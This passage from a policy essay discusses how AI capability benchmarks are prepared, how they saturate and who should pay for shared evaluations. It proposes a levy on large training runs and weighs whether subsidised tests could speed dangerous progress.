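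The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. All the models had 14 billion weights or fewer, and only two of the benchmarks required written answers, so it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or agentic tests.

Equal preparation would suit checkpoints in some respects. It would stop a change in training data from looking like a gain in ability when the model has only learned the test format. It might also reveal an ability earlier in a run, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models became visible in much smaller ones after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned on about 200 million tokens of mathematics examples, which they used three times. Preparing 100 checkpoints this way would add about 1% to the compute for pre-training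 on 6 trillion tokens.

Preparing a model to be tested for a dangerous ability is risky, because the tester has to collect material that teaches the ability and ends up with a copy of the model that is better at it. A developer could reduce the risk by using harmless stand-in tasks, or by keeping the prepared copy under strict security and deleting it after the test.

Benchmarks also saturate: the best models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, noted that leading models scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it was released, and that OpenAI soon reported 25% for o3. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o3 scored 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for experts with doctorates. A saturated test can still be useful for tracking early checkpoints, which score far below the maximum,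 but it can't show whether later ones are still improving.

### Who pays for tests

Someone has to keep paying for a shared test after its release, because its questions become less useful over time and its software needs repairs. Hillebrandt asked governments to subsidise tests but did not say how. Several kinds of funder already pay for them, though few publish what they spend.

Developers usually pay for tests of their own checkpoints. Ai2 did so for Olmo 3, and got a better model in return. Taxpayers pay for UK AISI and NIST. In autumn 2025, UK AISI had a three-month, £53,000 contract with Arcadia Impact to maintain the Inspect library, which benefits all its users.

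Philanthropists have paid for new tests. In a call for proposals that ran until April 2025, Open Philanthropy offered grants it expected to range from $200,000 to $5 million. The British and American institutes had already used tests from its earlier funding round, including the cyberattack benchmark Cybench, to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Such grants benefit test builders first, then the governments and developers that get the tests free.

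Industry has pooled work more visibly than money. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited organisations to contribute expertise, products, data or models to joint research on evaluation. Members gain methods they would otherwise have to develop alone. Funders can pool larger sums. UK AISI's Alignment Project, a coalition, had raised £27 million by February 2026, but that money is for alignment research rather than capability tests.

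Cloud providers could offer free GPU time or run tests for the developers who rent their machines. Published examples that state the amounts involved are hard to find. In May 2026, Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and develops models, began a partnership with UK AISI that covers evaluating high-risk capabilities.

The source of the money affects which tests happen and how far outsiders can trust them:

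| Payer | Independence | Small developers | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak if the company chooses both the tester and the test | Bear the heaviest burden, because a test costs as much to build for a small model as for a large one | As much as improves the product or the law demands |
| Taxpayers | Strong towards companies, less so towards a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed | Benefit from free tools and tests | Varies with public budgets |
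| Philanthropy | Strong towards companies, but the funder decides which dangers matter | Benefit if they can get access to the tests | More new tests, with less certain money for upkeep |
| Industry pool | Moderate, since large members may favour tests that suit them | Benefit if they can join without paying an equal share | More than companies would do alone, unless many wait for others to pay |
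| Cloud provider | Weak if it also develops models or fears losing a customer | Benefit if they rent their GPUs | More automated tests, but little help with staff |

Access to the questions can affect a test's independence, as can funding. Open Philanthropy pointed out that OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath benchmark when it reported o3's score. This does not show that the company trained on the problems, but it makes the score harder for outsiders to trust. A developer can pay for a test without compromising its independence if somebody else chooses the tester, keeps the questions and decides what to publish.

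### Splitting the bill

The case for public money rests on the fact that a good test is expensive to build but costs little to run again. If a test costs F to build and c per run, and m developers each run it k times, the total cost is F + mkc when they share it and m(F + kc) when each builds its own, so sharing saves (m − 1)F.

Without help, the test might never be built. Suppose it costs $1 million and is worth $200,000 to each of ten developers and $3 million to everyone else, who would get earlier warning of a dangerous model. The total benefit is $5 million, but no single developer would spend $1 million to gain $200,000. Each would prefer to wait for another to pay. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Free software such as Inspect fits this description. Secret test questions fit it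 less well, because each use raises the risk that they leak.

In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff for the Inspect library and got enough for 1.2. Arcadia had to ask private donors for $50,000 to cover three months, although two governments' institutes relied on its work. The donors provided the money, but two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over. Full staffing would have cost about £90,000 for the three months. At that rate, a year of full staffing would cost about 1% of a $50 million training run.

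The opposing argument applies the "polluter pays" principle to developers. They create the risk and expect to profit from the model, so it seems unfair to charge taxpayers for finding out how dangerous it is. Making companies pay also adds some of training's cost to society to its price, as an emissions charge does for a factory. The European code in effect follows this principle by requiring the company that provides the model to test it.

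The fairness argument for charging developers is strong, at least for large companies. The economic argument is weaker than it looks, because automated tests cost so little compared with a large training run that paying for them would hardly discourage anyone from training. A fee for each test could even do harm, because companies that can choose how many checkpoints to test would have a reason to test fewer. Charging developers therefore works best when the law sets a minimum number of tests or when the charge does not depend on how many they run.

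These arguments apply to different costs, so a government could act on both. A common fund would pay the fixed costs of writing questions, measuring how well human experts do, maintaining software and replacing leaked questions. The developer would pay the running costs, including computing, the engineers who prepare checkpoints, and any pause in training. To respect the polluter-pays principle, the government could finance the fund with a levy on large training runs instead of general taxation.

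For example, suppose companies carry out 50 runs a year above the threshold, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI expects models above 10²⁶ operations to appear, and each run costs $50 million. A levy of 0.2% would take $100,000 from each run and raise $5 million a year. That would pay for full staffing of the Inspect library, at just under $500,000, and four new tests at $1 million each. A company that also ran the seven agentic benchmarks on 100 checkpoints, for a total of about $79,000, would spend less than 0.4% of the cost of its run on the levy and the benchmarks combined.

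A levy also separates payment from control, because a company would contribute the same amount whether its results were good or bad. The fund would still need managers who are independent of the companies, and a rule against letting the largest contributors choose the tests. Companies below the threshold would pay nothing and could use the shared tests. For those that have to carry out a full assessment, the fund could also cover part of the running costs, since a small company may lack the specialists the assessment requires.

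Human uplift trials fall partly on each side of this division. A trial tests one model, so it is a running cost, but the result helps every developer interpret its own automated biology tests. The fund could reasonably pay for an occasional trial on a leading model, while a developer would pay for any extra trial that its own model's scores made necessary.

### Could subsidies speed up dangerous progress?

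Some people who work on AI safety object to funding capability tests at all, because they think a subsidy meant to improve safety would partly pay for faster development. A regulator can use a test of how well a model does AI research to decide when to worry, but the developer can use the same results to find where the model is weak. High scores on public benchmarks also attract customers and investors, so companies compete on them.

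The usual reply is that developers already have plenty of internal tests and would make the same progress without public ones. Outsiders lack those tests, so they gain much more from a shared benchmark than developers do. Governments also need agreed measurements before they can write rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Ai2's work shows that frequent tests help engineers build better models, because Ai2 used test scores to choose much of its training data. But in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the newer models' advantage disappeared after equal preparation. If that result is typical, much of what developers gain by aiming at a question-and-answer benchmark comes from practice for that benchmark and adds little to the model's underlying ability.

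Agentic tests deserve more caution. Developers also need realistic tasks with an automatic grader for reinforcement learning, so publishing such a test can give them training material. The fund could keep the tasks private and let an institute run them, or publish only a small sample. It could also favour tests of abilities that developers have little commercial reason to improve, such as knowledge of biological weapons, where a test is useful mainly as a warning. Research ability is the hardest case, because companies are eager to improve it and outsiders urgently need to know when models acquire it. The argument for funding a test of research ability is strongest if the developer sees its score but never the tasks.
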